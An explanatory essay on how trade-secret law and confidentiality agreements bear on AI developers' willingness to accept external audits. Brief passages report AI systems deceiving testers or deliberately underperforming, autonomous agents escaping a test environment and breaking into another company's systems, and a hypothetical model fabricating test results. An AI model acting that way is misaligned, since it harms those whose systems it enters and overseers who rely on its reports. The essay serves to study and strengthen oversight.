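# Trade-secret protections and developers' incentive to accept external AI audits

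## External audits, sensitive material and the argument to be tested

In an external audit of an AI developer, an independent organisation uses non-public information to assess the company's models, systems or safety practices. Many of these auditors call themselves evaluators or assessors. Other industries have long had such audits. Accountants, for example, read a company's private books and publish an opinion on them. In AI, external audits are new and mostly voluntary, and people still disagree about how much an outsider should get to see. Developers object that deep access would put their trade secrets at risk. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is worth money because rivals lack it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Supporters of auditing answer that contracts, controlled rooms and technical safeguards can protect those secrets, and that developers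 benefit from audits because outsiders find flaws their own staff missed.

### How an audit differs from other tests

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which has 48 authors, several of whom work for organisations that carry out such assessments. The paper divides auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, for instance that a training run used a stated amount of computing power. Evaluation means measuring a developer's systems and practices against a standard, which may be the law, common industry practice or the developer's own policy.

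Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this vocabulary is premature. She argues that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Auditing against standards makes up for the shortage of claims but not the shortage of measurements. For now, "audit" has a looser sense in AI than in accounting. It means that an outsider sees things the public cannot see and forms a judgement.

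Internal testing has the advantage in access, since a developer's own staff can look at everything, but it lacks independence. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough also wants to release it before its rivals release theirs, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. OpenAI supplements its own evaluations with outside tests. Since GPT-4, it has given outside teams early versions of its models before release and let them apply their own methods.

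Outsiders can test a public product without permission, but their tests cover only what the developer has chosen to sell. Brundage and colleagues give several reasons to expect such tests to miss more over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only in-house, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers. They may also publish less about their safeguards, because attackers read what they publish. And a capable model may deceive its testers or deliberately underperform.

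Even a private test of the finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this with an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident happened well before there was a final version to test. Apollo Research is an evaluator that wants deeper access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports the argument. The inquiry that followed was narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

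Developers have since promised more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that in September 2026 leading companies committed to "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, who work for the auditor but are based inside the developer. After signing a White House accord on outside evaluation, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive such access. OpenAI's version is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief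 executive had pledged.

### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the internal activity they produce as the model works on an answer. Gray-box access lies in between. An auditor might see the probabilities behind each word of an answer, or the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning the model writes out before answering. The boundaries between these levels are loose. For example, Brundage and colleagues class chains of thought as gray-box in their glossary, but include them in the lightest audit they describe, which otherwise gives only black-box access.

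The access an auditor needs depends on the question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that inputs and outputs may be enough to show unlawful discrimination, but that judging the damage from malicious use of a large language model may require much more access.

Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with small neural networks as the auditors. They varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to the first layer of internal activity was crucial. Access was decisive in the third task, catching a developer that had passed off the model's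 response to one input as its response to another. The first and third tasks used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, they suggest that an auditor with a narrow question can sometimes do without access to the most valuable secrets. They also suggest a problem, because a developer that cheats is the least willing to grant the access that would expose it.

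Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much a sceptical outsider could rely on the result. At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, works mainly through an API (the interface through which software queries a model) and takes much of what the company says on trust. Level 2 lasts months and draws on gray-box access, staff interviews and internal documents such as unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Level 3 is a multi-year engagement with white-box access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern. Level 4 adds continuous checks that could catch a company actively trying to deceive, and is rigorous enough for verifying a treaty. They loosely estimate the cost at $300,000–$600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2 and several million a year for the higher levels.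 In January 2026 they judged that only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if there was investment in standard methods and in protocols for protecting intellectual property.

### What an auditor may need to see, and what a leak would cost

Even the model outputs that customers see every day can be misused. According to Goyal and colleagues, people have used API access alone to reverse-engineer a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train an imitation on its answers and break its safeguards. Paying customers can try all of this too, so an auditor adds to the exposure mainly when the model is unreleased or the developer lifts its usual limit on the number of queries.

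Auditors also ask for versions of a model without safeguards. A refusal to discuss nerve agents doesn't show what the model could have explained, so auditors need a version that will answer to estimate the worst case. If that version's answers leaked, they would considerably help someone planning an attack, though they would be of little use to a rival company.

The weights are the finished product, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the filters and monitoring that the developer puts around its public service. Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI developers that have had research secrets stolen, and they suspect other cases that never became public. A record of the model's internal activity on a few hundred prompts reveals far less than the weights do, although it could also help a rival work out how the model is built.

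Training and compute records let an auditor see how the developer made a model and whether it has carried out large training runs it did not disclose. For a competitor, the same records are close to a recipe, since they contain the architecture, the settings and the division of hardware between projects. Some training datasets also contain personal information about people outside the company, and privacy law may restrict who can look at them. NTIA gives the example of an auditor who might need personal data about loan applicants to test a lending system for discrimination.

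Incident reports describe what went wrong, which safeguard failed to catch it and what the company did next. Auditors want this information, but so do attackers, particularly if the weakness hasn't been fixed. The reports may also include users' conversations. An auditor can tell from meeting notes and decision logs whether the company followed its own rules when it released a model, or whether a manager overruled the people who were supposed to be able to stop the release. But these records may mix safety decisions that the company could show to anyone with product plans or a lawyer's advice.

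Audits can also expose sensitive information through interviews with staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and who considers a million documents no better than none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Conversation is also the hardest channel to control, because a developer can log who opened a file but cannot take back what an engineer has explained. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who say Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals.

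Even an honest auditor can add a security risk, because attackers can target anything it stores. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Commercial secrecy and secrecy for public safety

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute or training information, is commercially sensitive. Discussions of audits often call both kinds of material "confidential", although leaking them harms different people. If a rival learns a training method, the developer loses part of its lead, and customers may even benefit. But an attacker who learns how to get past the filter on questions about pathogens can harm people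 who had no say in the matter.

That difference affects which protections make sense. A developer may choose to risk its own trade secrets, and if an auditor discloses them, a court can at least try to compensate the developer with money. Money would be a poor remedy for an attack made possible by a leak. Barring auditors from working for competitors protects against those competitors, but not against criminals or foreign intelligence services.

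Model weights are both commercially sensitive and a security risk if leaked, since a rival or an attacker could use them. A finding that staff ignored a warning may be neither, because it would embarrass the company but wouldn't help anyone build a product or a weapon. The hardest material to handle is commercially valuable and also the evidence an auditor most needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, a new training method might be both a developer's main advantage and the reason its model misleads users.

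### The argument

The case that an audit serves the developer's own interest has four premises:

1. Fear of losing secrets is a main reason why developers refuse external audits.
2. Confidentiality arrangements can reduce that fear enough.
3. Auditors with the access that those arrangements make possible find flaws that the developer missed.
4. The developer is better off knowing of those flaws.

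Therefore a self-interested developer has reason to accept an external audit.

The argument depends heavily on the words "a main reason" in Premise 1. If a developer would refuse an audit anyway because of cost, delay or bad publicity, protecting its secrets will change little. Goyal and colleagues attribute the resistance to trade secrets and privacy, and the worries that Reuters describes support that explanation. But both accounts rely largely on the reasons companies give, and a company that feared embarrassment would have a motive to cite trade secrets instead.

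In premise 2, "enough" means that any remaining risk is smaller than whatever the developer gains. Brundage and colleagues are hopeful that this condition can be met, because companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (specialists a company hires to break into its own systems).

Premise 3 covers only flaws that the developer's staff would not have caught in time. Access to sensitive material must also have made a difference to finding them, since auditors can find a flaw that any customer could find without the developer revealing any secrets. As for premise 4, a company can usually repair a flaw more cheaply before an accident than after one, but once it knows of the flaw it can no longer plead ignorance.

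None of the four premises mentions publication, so consultants who reported privately to the board would satisfy all four without the public learning anything.

Trade-secret law, which comes next, bears on premises 1 and 2, because a developer's fear should depend partly on what the law still protects after an outsider has seen a secret. The sections on confidentiality agreements, on data rooms and on-site work, and on tests that do not reveal the model examine whether premise 2 holds. Redaction also tests premise 2, since an arrangement that protects every secret may leave the auditor with little to publish. It is relevant to premise 1 as well, because the passages a developer strikes out show what it was afraid of. The record of past audits tests premise 3, and the advantages and disadvantages of learning about a flaw test premise 4. The argument leaves out the motives that customers, insurers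 and governments give developers, which could lead a developer to accept an audit even if one of the premises fails. The final section assesses all four premises together.

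## What trade-secret law protects when an outsider is shown a secret

A developer that shows a secret to an auditor under a duty of confidence normally keeps its legal rights in that secret and can sue if the auditor misuses it. With the right paperwork, then, a developer need not fear losing those rights merely by accepting an audit. It has more reason to fear a leak, because courts can punish a leak much more easily than undo it.

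### The legal test

American trade-secret law comes mainly from two texts. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is a model law from 1979 that nearly every state has adopted in some form. WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, publishes both, the first with the older criminal provisions and the second with its drafters' comments. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gave member states until June 2018 to make their laws comply.

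Almost any kind of information, from source code to business plans, can qualify under all three, and the owner doesn't have to register it. The law separately requires that the information be secret, that it have value because it is secret, and that the owner take reasonable steps to protect it.

To be a trade secret, information must be secret from the people who could profit from it. In an example from the Uniform Act's drafters, a method of casting metal that every foundry knows is not a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it. Information that a competitor could readily look up is not a trade secret either. Under the EU directive, a particular combination can be secret even when its parts are not. This matters in AI because a training recipe may consist largely of published techniques combined in an unpublished way.

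A trade secret's value can be "actual or potential", so an idea that the developer hasn't yet used can qualify. But the value must come from other people not knowing the information. A company's fire-safety certificate doesn't qualify, because it would be just as valuable if everyone had read it.

The Uniform Act's drafters include telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling who enters the plant among the reasonable steps a company can take. Courts do not expect a company to prevent all spying. In one case the drafters cite, photographing a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane counted as an improper way to learn its layout, although flying over it was otherwise legal.

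### Patents, confidential information and classified information

A patent gives its holder a monopoly on an invention for a fixed number of years in exchange for publishing it. A trade secret has no expiry date, but its owner has no claim against a rival who discovers it independently or works it out from a product bought on the open market. Two developers can therefore own the same secret without knowing it. According to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies turn to trade-secret suits partly because other intellectual-property law gives their technology little protection.

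Confidential information is a wider category than trade secrets. Two parties can agree to keep almost anything confidential, including a memo about a quarrel between executives that no competitor could use. The Uniform Act leaves contractual duties to other law, so a developer may be able to sue an auditor for breach of contract over material that was never a trade secret. An auditor therefore cannot infer much about a document's trade-secret status from a "confidential" label.

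Information becomes classified when a government decides that releasing it would harm national security. An auditor would need government clearance to see it, and a developer can't waive that requirement by signing an agreement. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) notes that the inner workings of some advanced systems might be both commercial and national-security secrets. Even when a trade secret is unclassified, US law sets a higher maximum prison sentence for stealing it to benefit a foreign government (fifteen years) than for ordinary theft (ten years).

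### Why the duty of confidence matters

If an auditor agrees to keep a training recipe confidential and then reads it, the recipe keeps its value because rivals still don't know it. The agreement is also evidence that the developer took reasonable steps to keep the recipe secret. The Uniform Act's drafters say that "controlled disclosure to employees and licensees" is compatible with secrecy, and the same reasoning applies to an auditor.

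The agreement also limits what the auditor may do with the secret. An auditor who learns a recipe under a duty to protect it, then discloses or uses it without consent, commits what the law calls misappropriation, even if the auditor first saw the recipe with permission. If the auditor passes it to a rival that knows, or has reason to know, that it came from a breach of confidence, the rival also commits misappropriation by using it. The European rules work the same way.

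An auditor with no duty of confidentiality could describe the recipe at a conference without breaking any promise. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that an owner who tells a secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right, because that right consists of being able to keep others out. A duty can arise from the circumstances even if nobody signs anything, but a developer relying on that would have to prove afterwards what both sides had understood.

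A legally required audit does not necessarily remove trade-secret protection. Under the EU directive, an auditor who acquires secrets in a statutory audit does so lawfully, but remains bound by any duty of confidentiality that other law imposes.

An auditor can also commit misappropriation by acquiring information through improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. In Europe, copying files without authorisation is unlawful even if the person never uses them, so an auditor with permission to read one folder could break the law by copying files from another. Someone who receives a trade secret by mistake can also be liable for passing it on after realising that it is one.

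### What a court can do before and after a leak

Before a leak, a developer can ask a court for an injunction forbidding the auditor to use or disclose the secret. American courts can act against threatened as well as actual misappropriation, and can order a person to return documents. In extraordinary circumstances, a federal court can have property seized without warning its holder. The applicant must show, among other things, that the holder would evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned, which would be hard to show about an established auditing organisation. European courts can provisionally ban disclosure on evidence that unlawful disclosure is happening or imminent.

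All of this requires the developer to know about the misappropriation before it happens. If it finds out too late, it can claim its losses plus any of the wrongdoer's profits not already counted in those losses, or else a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, a US court can add up to twice that amount, for a total of up to three times. The EU directive provides for compensation but doesn't require punitive damages.

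These remedies have limits that matter for AI. Under the Uniform Act, an injunction should last only as long as the wrongdoer's head start. If B steals A's secret and C later works it out honestly, a court should lift the injunction against B once B no longer has an advantage over C. Damages are limited in the same way. Rival AI developers often reach similar results within months of each other, so the head start may be short. An auditor may also be much smaller than its client. If its leak cost a developer a billion dollars, the developer could win in court, bankrupt the auditor and still recover very little.

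Lawsuits also do little about outsiders who steal from the auditor. A foreign intelligence service, for example, is unlikely to pay damages, even though the American statute covers conduct abroad if an act in furtherance of the offence took place in the United States.

### Applying the test to an AI developer's secrets

The weights of a closed model readily qualify as a trade secret, and Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, treats them as a standard example. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that protection. Imitating a model from its outputs is harder to classify as misappropriation, because American law expressly excludes reverse engineering from the improper means of acquiring a secret. The EU directive also allows reverse engineering, but only by someone under no valid duty to refrain from it. An audit contract that forbids training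 on the model's outputs would therefore give a European developer a stronger trade-secret claim as well as a contractual one.

Knowledge that a method failed can also be a trade secret. The Uniform Act's drafters wrote that lengthy, expensive research proving that a process won't work "could be of great value to a competitor". They also dropped an older requirement that the owner be using the secret continuously in its business. Abandoned training runs therefore fall within the definition, and a safety auditor may want to read about them. Misuse would be hard to detect, because a rival that uses the knowledge to avoid a failed method doesn't produce a copy that anyone could compare with the original.

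According to Hattingh, the fact that a developer has achieved some capability could be a trade secret, if the company treats it as one and disclosure would reduce its lead. That seems right in principle, since a rival might spend heavily on a goal once it knew the goal was reachable. But Hattingh notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) that companies can more easily claim specific "nuts and bolts" than general facts, which give less away. A claim to secrecy over a capability also expires when the product goes on sale and customers can see what it does. The claim is strongest for an unreleased model, so an auditor testing before release has to be careful even with a one-sentence conclusion.

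The American definition of a trade secret covers information regardless of whether or how anyone has stored it, so a recipe that an auditor remembers when it next works for a rival gets the same protection as a photocopied one. But the EU directive excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. In the US, a federal court can't stop people from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

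Much of what an auditor learns falls somewhere between a specific secret and general skill. An auditor who has seen three approaches fail at one company will steer the next company away from them, perhaps without noticing. Misuse is also difficult to prove. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit by the AI company xAI because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. A developer suing over a former auditor would face much the same problem. The worry that embedded staff might carry knowledge to competitors, which Reuters attributed to Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore concerns a real weakness in the law.

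### Whether a safety flaw can be a trade secret

Suppose an auditor finds that a model sometimes fabricates the results of tests it was supposed to run. Publishing the finding would reduce the developer's sales, but that doesn't make it a trade secret. In a footnote to *Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors. If sales fall because disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects, the product has become less valuable to consumers, but the owner hasn't lost a trade secret. The Court was deciding when a government must pay for disclosing data, not whether a company can sue an auditor, but its reasoning applies fairly well to audits. Farley and Lansang doubt that a company would openly argue that a harmful effect of its system has competitive value worth protecting.

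Two arguments support treating a flaw as a trade secret. First, a competitor could profit by advertising the flaw, and the American definition refers to people who can gain economically from the "disclosure or use" of information. Second, the recitals of the EU directive describe information as commercially valuable where its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, which sounds broad enough to include bad news. But the directive's binding definition requires value that comes from secrecy, and a company whose sales depend on customers not knowing about a defect would be making an unattractive case.

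The cause of the flaw may be a trade secret even if the flaw itself is not. If a new training method causes the fabrication, a rival would benefit from knowing to avoid that method, so the explanation resembles any other knowledge of a failed method. Trade-secret law may well allow an auditor to report that the model fabricates results but not to explain why. Readers may then be unable to judge whether a proposed repair will work.

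Even when a finding includes a trade secret, the public interest can weigh in favour of disclosing it. The EU directive protects a person who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. An honest mistake in training probably isn't misconduct, though hiding it from customers might be. American courts can protect the public interest less directly, by refusing an injunction. In a case cited by the Uniform Act's drafters, a judge refused to stop a company from supplying a weapons control system based on misappropriated secrets, because stopping it would have endangered soldiers in Vietnam. But a court's discretion over injunctions gives an auditor less assurance than a defence written into the law, and neither necessarily determines whether a contract still binds the auditor.

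### Reports to officials, and what officials may pass on

Federal law gives individuals immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity, set out in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, applies whether the suspected violation is civil or criminal. It also covers court filings under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't can still sue the worker, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees.

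The immunity has gaps for auditors. It doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist or who breaks into files to get the evidence. It applies to "an individual", so it is less clear whether the auditing organisation is protected. It also covers only liability under trade-secret law, so a developer might still try a claim for breach of contract. The largest gap is that a dangerous model may not break any law. An auditor who discovers that a model can help design a pathogen doesn't necessarily have a violation to report, even though the government would want to know.

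Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and carry out their tasks, and they must secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it. The article makes an exception for cases where the trade-secrets directive permits disclosure, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78 would reassure a developer dealing with a regulator more than one that voluntarily hires a private auditor, since that auditor may have no role in applying the Act.

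### When a government requires publication

A company can show a regulator a trade secret in confidence without losing its protection. If the regulator publishes the secret, that protection ends, and in the US the company may argue that the government has taken its property and owes compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *Monsanto*, the company had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register pesticides. It objected when a 1978 law allowed the agency to disclose much of that data and use it in considering other companies' applications.

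The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking that required compensation. Data submitted later had no such protection, because Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit in exchange for permission to sell. The Court also ruled against Monsanto on data from before October 1972, when the agency had not promised confidentiality. Justice O'Connor disagreed on that point because a criminal statute already forbade officials to reveal trade secrets.

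A later ruling gave companies more protection. In 2002, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". According to Hattingh, the judges found that the long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret created a reasonable expectation of secrecy, even without an explicit promise. Farley and Lansang attribute the ruling to the law's low threshold for publication. The two readings are compatible, and a state could address both by setting a higher threshold before an industry comes to expect secrecy.

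Hattingh applies that lesson to AI and worries that transparency laws that let developers redact any trade secret will create the expectation that later blocks stricter rules. That expectation would not be absolute, because *Monsanto* quotes a 1919 decision under which a manufacturer's right to keep its processes secret is subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product.

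California is now testing how far that power extends to AI. Its law AB 2013 requires generative AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, with no exception for trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic complied, but xAI sued, arguing that the law takes its property. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Lawfare, xAI had failed to show that the required summaries threatened any trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reported that xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November to reverse the decision, and that the court had published no ruling by 28 November.

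## What a confidentiality agreement with an auditor must settle

A private auditor's duty of confidence usually comes from a confidentiality agreement (NDA), a contract that limits how the recipient of information may use it and whom they may tell. It can also determine what the auditor may say after the audit, even about findings that trade-secret law would not protect.

AI developers mostly negotiate these contracts one at a time, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. One public example is the contract Northeastern University signed in March 2020 to audit Pymetrics, a start-up that used online games and machine learning to screen job applicants. Christo Wilson, the computer scientist who led the audit, has published the contract on a web page titled *Algorithm Audits*. Pymetrics' models were tiny by today's standards, but the contract covers most of what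 an AI developer and its auditor have to agree on.

### What is confidential and who may use it

The agreement must first define confidential information, because most of the other duties apply only to what the definition covers. Under the Pymetrics contract, written material was confidential if the company marked it as proprietary. Spoken information was confidential only if the company said so at the time and put it in writing within thirty days. Source code, data, trade secrets and know-how about building the models were confidential without a label. Written information and data that the project produced did not count as the company's secrets.

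The agreement must exclude the audit's findings from what it treats as confidential. If it covers everything the auditor learns, the auditor can publish nothing without permission. Even under a narrower definition, a developer can get much the same result by marking every page confidential. The auditor therefore needs the right to challenge a label and a neutral person who can settle the dispute quickly. The Pymetrics contract had no such procedure.

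Confidentiality agreements usually exempt information that is public, that the recipient already knew or that someone else lawfully passed on. They often exempt independent discoveries too, but the Pymetrics contract limited this exemption to discoveries by people without access to the secret. An auditor who reads an internal memo about a weakness and later finds the same weakness in the public product could therefore lose the exemption. One precaution is to keep part of the team away from such memos. Wilson also had a contractual right to decline confidential information, so he could avoid receiving secrets he didn't need.

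The agreement should let the auditor use confidential information to test the system, write its report, check later repairs and defend its conclusions if the developer disputes them, but not to build a product. The Pymetrics contract was stricter. The audit team could use confidential information only to validate the company's modelling method as the work plan described, and could not use it to continue the project outside the agreement.

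Pymetrics' clause on permitted uses did little harm in a narrow audit of fairness. But if an auditor hired to test a chatbot's filters found signs that the model deceives its testers, a similar clause would stop the auditor from investigating them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope of their work as issues emerge, and the clause on permitted uses has to allow that.

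The contract should also name the people who may see the material. Northeastern could share Pymetrics's material with staff and students who needed it and had accepted similar duties. It had to tell the company who they were, but it didn't need approval. This notice lets a developer object if someone on the list is about to join a rival. A right of approval would also let the developer keep out known critics or an outside specialist whom the auditor needs. The list should always include the auditor's lawyers, so that the auditor can get advice on whether a disclosure would break the contract.

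### Duration, deletion and memory

The confidentiality duties in the Pymetrics contract ended three years after the contract took effect. One clause barred the audit team from ever using the information for another purpose, but it was in the section that expired, so that ban apparently ended after three years too.

If the auditor's duty of confidentiality expires, the developer may lose its rights in the secrets it covered, under the reasoning in *Monsanto*. But a permanent duty over everything would prevent the auditor from ever explaining why it approved a system that later failed. Setting different periods for different material makes more sense. A product plan may need protection only until launch. A training method may need it for as long as it remains a trade secret, and a way around the filter on questions about pathogens may need it for as long as it would still work. The auditor's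 own findings need at most a short delay while the developer makes repairs.

Requiring auditors to delete data too early can ruin an audit. Northeastern had to delete Pymetrics' data within 24 hours of the project's completion date, but had up to sixty days after that date to deliver its final report. If both sides had kept to those limits, the auditors could have been finishing the report without the data, and nobody could have rechecked a disputed figure unless Pymetrics supplied the data again. Another clause let the recipient's lawyer keep one archival copy of other confidential material, which partly solved the problem for that material. A developer that won't let the auditor's side keep a copy could keep a sealed one itself, or deposit one with a third party, and agree to reopen it if anyone contests the findings. Also requiring auditors to destroy their own notes protects few secrets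 and removes the evidence for their conclusions.

No contract can make auditors forget what they learned. Some technology contracts have a "residuals" clause, which lets people use whatever they retain in unaided memory. Such a clause is too permissive for an AI audit, because a good engineer can remember the outline of a training recipe. A ban on using anything learned would be just as bad, since auditors improve by seeing how systems fail. The contract can instead set limits by subject. The auditor may keep using its test methods and general knowledge of what goes wrong, but may not use or pass on the developer's architecture, settings or unpublished training techniques, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The Pymetrics contract had no clause on memory and dealt with the problem by restricting the lead auditor's next job.

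### Later work for competitors

Wilson had to sign Pymetrics' *Non-Competition Agreement* before he could see any code. For six months after the project, he could not knowingly take a job with a competitor in a way that would rely on the company's proprietary information. The agreement expressly allowed him to consult on algorithmic fairness. On his web page, he summarises it as a promise not to work for any competitor, which is broader than the actual terms.

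The exception for consulting made the restriction tolerable, since an auditor could otherwise have lost its livelihood by taking on one client. A ban on auditing rivals would be especially harmful in AI, where only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An auditor that could work for only one of them would depend on that company's goodwill and could never compare its safeguards with those of other companies. A waiting period before an auditor may help a rival train models would protect the developer's secrets without this harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods for moves in both directions, because an auditor who hopes to be hired by the developer also has a reason to judge it leniently.

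### Subpoenas and reports to regulators

A court or government agency may order an auditor to hand over confidential material. The Pymetrics contract allowed disclosure required by law, regulation or a valid government demand, as long as the auditor promptly told the company so that it could seek protection. This arrangement is common and fair, though the auditor should have to give notice only where the law permits it. The contract should also limit disclosure to what the order requires. The clause becomes oppressive if it makes the auditor fight every order at its own expense or lets the developer control the auditor's reply.

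Compelled disclosure doesn't help an auditor who finds something alarming before any official asks about it. The Pymetrics contract had no clause on voluntary reports to a regulator. Northeastern could publish its findings, so it could presumably have told an agency about them, but it had no clear right to hand over the source code that would prove them.

Federal whistleblower immunity gives little protection to an auditor who reports a model that is dangerous but legal. A contract can allow such reports by naming the agencies the auditor may approach, describing the dangers that justify a report and requiring a secure channel. These terms limit how many people learn the secret. If the auditor must first get the developer's consent, the developer can block the report. Even a duty to notify the developer first can defeat the report's purpose when the auditor suspects that someone will destroy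 records.

### Why a small auditor's promise to pay deters little

A small auditor may be unable to pay the damages a contract specifies, and even a large institution may refuse to take on much risk. Northeastern limited its liability to the fee of $104,465 and excluded lost revenue and profits, the losses a company would most expect from a leaked trade secret.

An invented example shows how little the damages clause can do. Suppose an audit carries a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $500 million, and the auditor could pay at most $5 million. The developer's expected uncompensated loss is the chance of a leak multiplied by the part of the loss it can't recover:

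1% × ($500 million − $5 million) = $4.95 million.

The developer can try to reduce that figure by recovering more money after a leak or by making a leak less likely.

| Invented case | Chance of a leak | Recoverable sum | Expected uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | $5 million | $4.95 million |
| Twice as much recoverable | 1% | $10 million | $4.90 million |
| Half the chance of a leak | 0.5% | $5 million | $2.475 million |
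| Enough recoverable to match halving the chance | 1% | $252.5 million | $2.475 million |

Doubling the recoverable damages saves the developer $50,000 on average, while halving the chance of a leak saves almost $2.5 million. Reducing the chance from 1% to 0.9% is worth as much as an extra $49.5 million in recoverable damages. An auditor with $5 million could not pay the damages in the last row of the table, whatever the contract says.

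The threat of damages can also reduce the chance of a leak by giving the auditor a reason to be careful, but only up to the limit of what the auditor can lose. Suppose a security measure costs $100,000 and halves the chance of a leak. An auditor with $5 million at stake would save $25,000 on average by adopting it, so it would not pay for the measure just to avoid a lawsuit. The developer would save $2.475 million on average, so it should be willing to buy the measure for the auditor or host the audit on its own premises.

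A clause that imposes huge damages for breach may discourage honest criticism more than it discourages leaks. An auditor that could go bankrupt over one disputed sentence will be tempted to delete it. It makes sense to cap liability for good-faith mistakes in a report while leaving the auditor fully liable for selling or deliberately leaking secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose a related legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

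Insurance would make more money available to compensate the developer. In the invented case, a policy paying $100 million on top of the auditor's own $5 million would reduce the developer's expected loss to $3.95 million. But the insurer would have to charge about $1 million to cover its average payout, and the auditor would probably add that to its fee. The premium would exceed Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the full price of the lightest kind of AI audit, so it could more than double that price. Insurance makes leaks less likely only if the insurer demands better security or charges careless auditors more. The insurer might also refuse to pay for a deliberate leak by an employee, which is one of the things developers fear.

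Professional sanctions could do more, because they put an auditor's future income at risk as well as its present assets. If a leak would also cost the hypothetical auditor $20 million in later business, it would have $25 million at stake. The $100,000 security measure would then be worth buying, because it would save the auditor $125,000 on average. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for AI auditors and a body that could revoke accreditation.

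Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares the first audits of hiring software with financial auditing and finds that the software audits largely lacked professional standards, auditor liability and government oversight. Sanctions for leaking also depend on tracing the leak to its source, and they do little to deter an auditor who is leaving the profession for a well-paid job at a rival developer.

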